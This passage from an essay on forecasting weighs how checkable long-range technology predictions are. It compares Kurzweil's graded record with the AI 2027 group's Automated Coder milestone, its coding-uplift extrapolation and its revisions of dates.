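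The volunteers were also told to ignore how easy a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. A percentage therefore measures how often someone is right, not their skill. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, because Caplan mostly makes cautious bets against other people's rash ones. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and called him an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, similarly judged an earlier set of futurists mediocre but not hopeless.

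One of Kurzweil's failed predictions can be checked against published figures, as with population, without a panel of judges. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and said it was already adding almost half a year. According to Luu, the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

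It is debatable how much any of this matters for Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 forecasts. Luu thinks the whole method is at fault, because Kurzweil expects exponential progress in almost every field and stretches the evidence to fit. But a year after the forecasts for 2019 fell due, a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology, and that several of his forecasts about speech and translation had come true in the previous few years. In 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported experts' objections that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build a machine that passes for human, a criticism that has held up less well than the forecast.

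Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* traces Kurzweil's date of 2045 to a forecast that a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s. Anybody will be able to check that number. But if computers reach it on time and human life has not been "irreversibly transformed", Kurzweil will have been wrong about the Singularity despite being right about computing power. If people can't agree on what counts as a transformed life, they may not be able to agree that he was wrong.

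### AI 2027 and the reply to the critics

Some forecasters do better than this. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, some running to 2050. He began grading them publicly every year with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). The most ambitious set of dated predictions about an intelligence explosion is AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI companies might automate their own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, published it with several colleagues in April 2025.

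Their group, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is far better than "superhuman" because it specifies a kind of company, a kind of work and a choice, and doesn't rely on a scale of intelligence.

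Our clairvoyant might still hesitate. She knows only what will happen, and no company is likely to face that choice, so she would have to guess what its managers would have done. She might also ask who counts as a software engineer. If research scientists spent their days directing coding agents after their company dismissed its engineers, one could argue either way about whether the scientists counted. These doubts are small compared with the ones about Vinge's event, and most observers would probably agree within a year or so on when the milestone had passed.

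Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The scenario kept 2027 in its title because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and that spring he moved it to mid-2028.

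The earlier forecasts in the sequence 2027, 2028, 2029, 2028 are for an intelligence explosion, and the later ones are for a coding milestone that should come before it, so the dates can't be read as one series. News reports confused such changes often enough that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had to explain them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence comes in, and these have moved theirs in both directions, unlike Kurzweil on life expectancy. Readers can credit them for this only if it is clear which event each date refers to.

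The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also compares the scenario with events, and finds that reality is moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group acknowledges some clear misses. In the scenario, China had merged its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which has not happened. The forecast did worst on public attention to AI. The group questions whether it chose the right survey, since AI seems much more prominent than that survey shows, but it still recorded the miss.

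### A clear target and a blurred start

Even with a clear milestone, a forecaster needs to know how close we are to it. The group used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but it now says nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It prefers "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028.

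The table shows the results for other values of uplift and target. An uplift of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026. A target of 32 comes from the group's fuller model.

| Uplift today | Months to reach 20 | Months to reach 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
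| 4 | 13 | 17 |

Moving the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, while changing the estimate of where we are now moves the date by more than two and a half years. The end point is fairly well defined here, although forecasters are usually criticized for not defining it, and the greater uncertainty is about the present.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue can be counted, as population can, but someone has to guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The group thinks time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and more directly related to coding than revenue is. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. The agreement is less impressive because he supplied the guesses for all three, and the group concedes in a note in the update that the forecasters may have been subconsciously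 biased towards their existing views.

The group admitted that it had not been clear whether it was predicting when the milestones would appear, or when they would appear if nobody slowed progress down. Its published notes implied the first, but some members were assuming the second. From mid-2026, all its forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible.

Stating this condition is honest, and it separates a technical question from a political one. It also makes the forecast depend on an "if", as von Foerster's did. When Anthropic delayed its next large training run in November 2026, the leading companies had arguably stopped going as fast as they could. If 2028 ends without an Automated Coder, critics will say that the forecast failed, and its defenders can reply that its condition was not met. To settle the matter, somebody would have to estimate how long the delays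 lasted and how much they slowed progress, since no census records either.

Even so, AI 2027 shows that the early part of an intelligence explosion can have testable milestones, and that forecasters can say in advance what would count against their forecasts. Later milestones, which are closer to what people mean by the Singularity, depend more on someone's judgment of what AI still lacks. The group's next major milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and two judges could differ by years over when it was reached, depending on which exceptions they think "virtually" allows. The group also forecasts a date for superintelligence.
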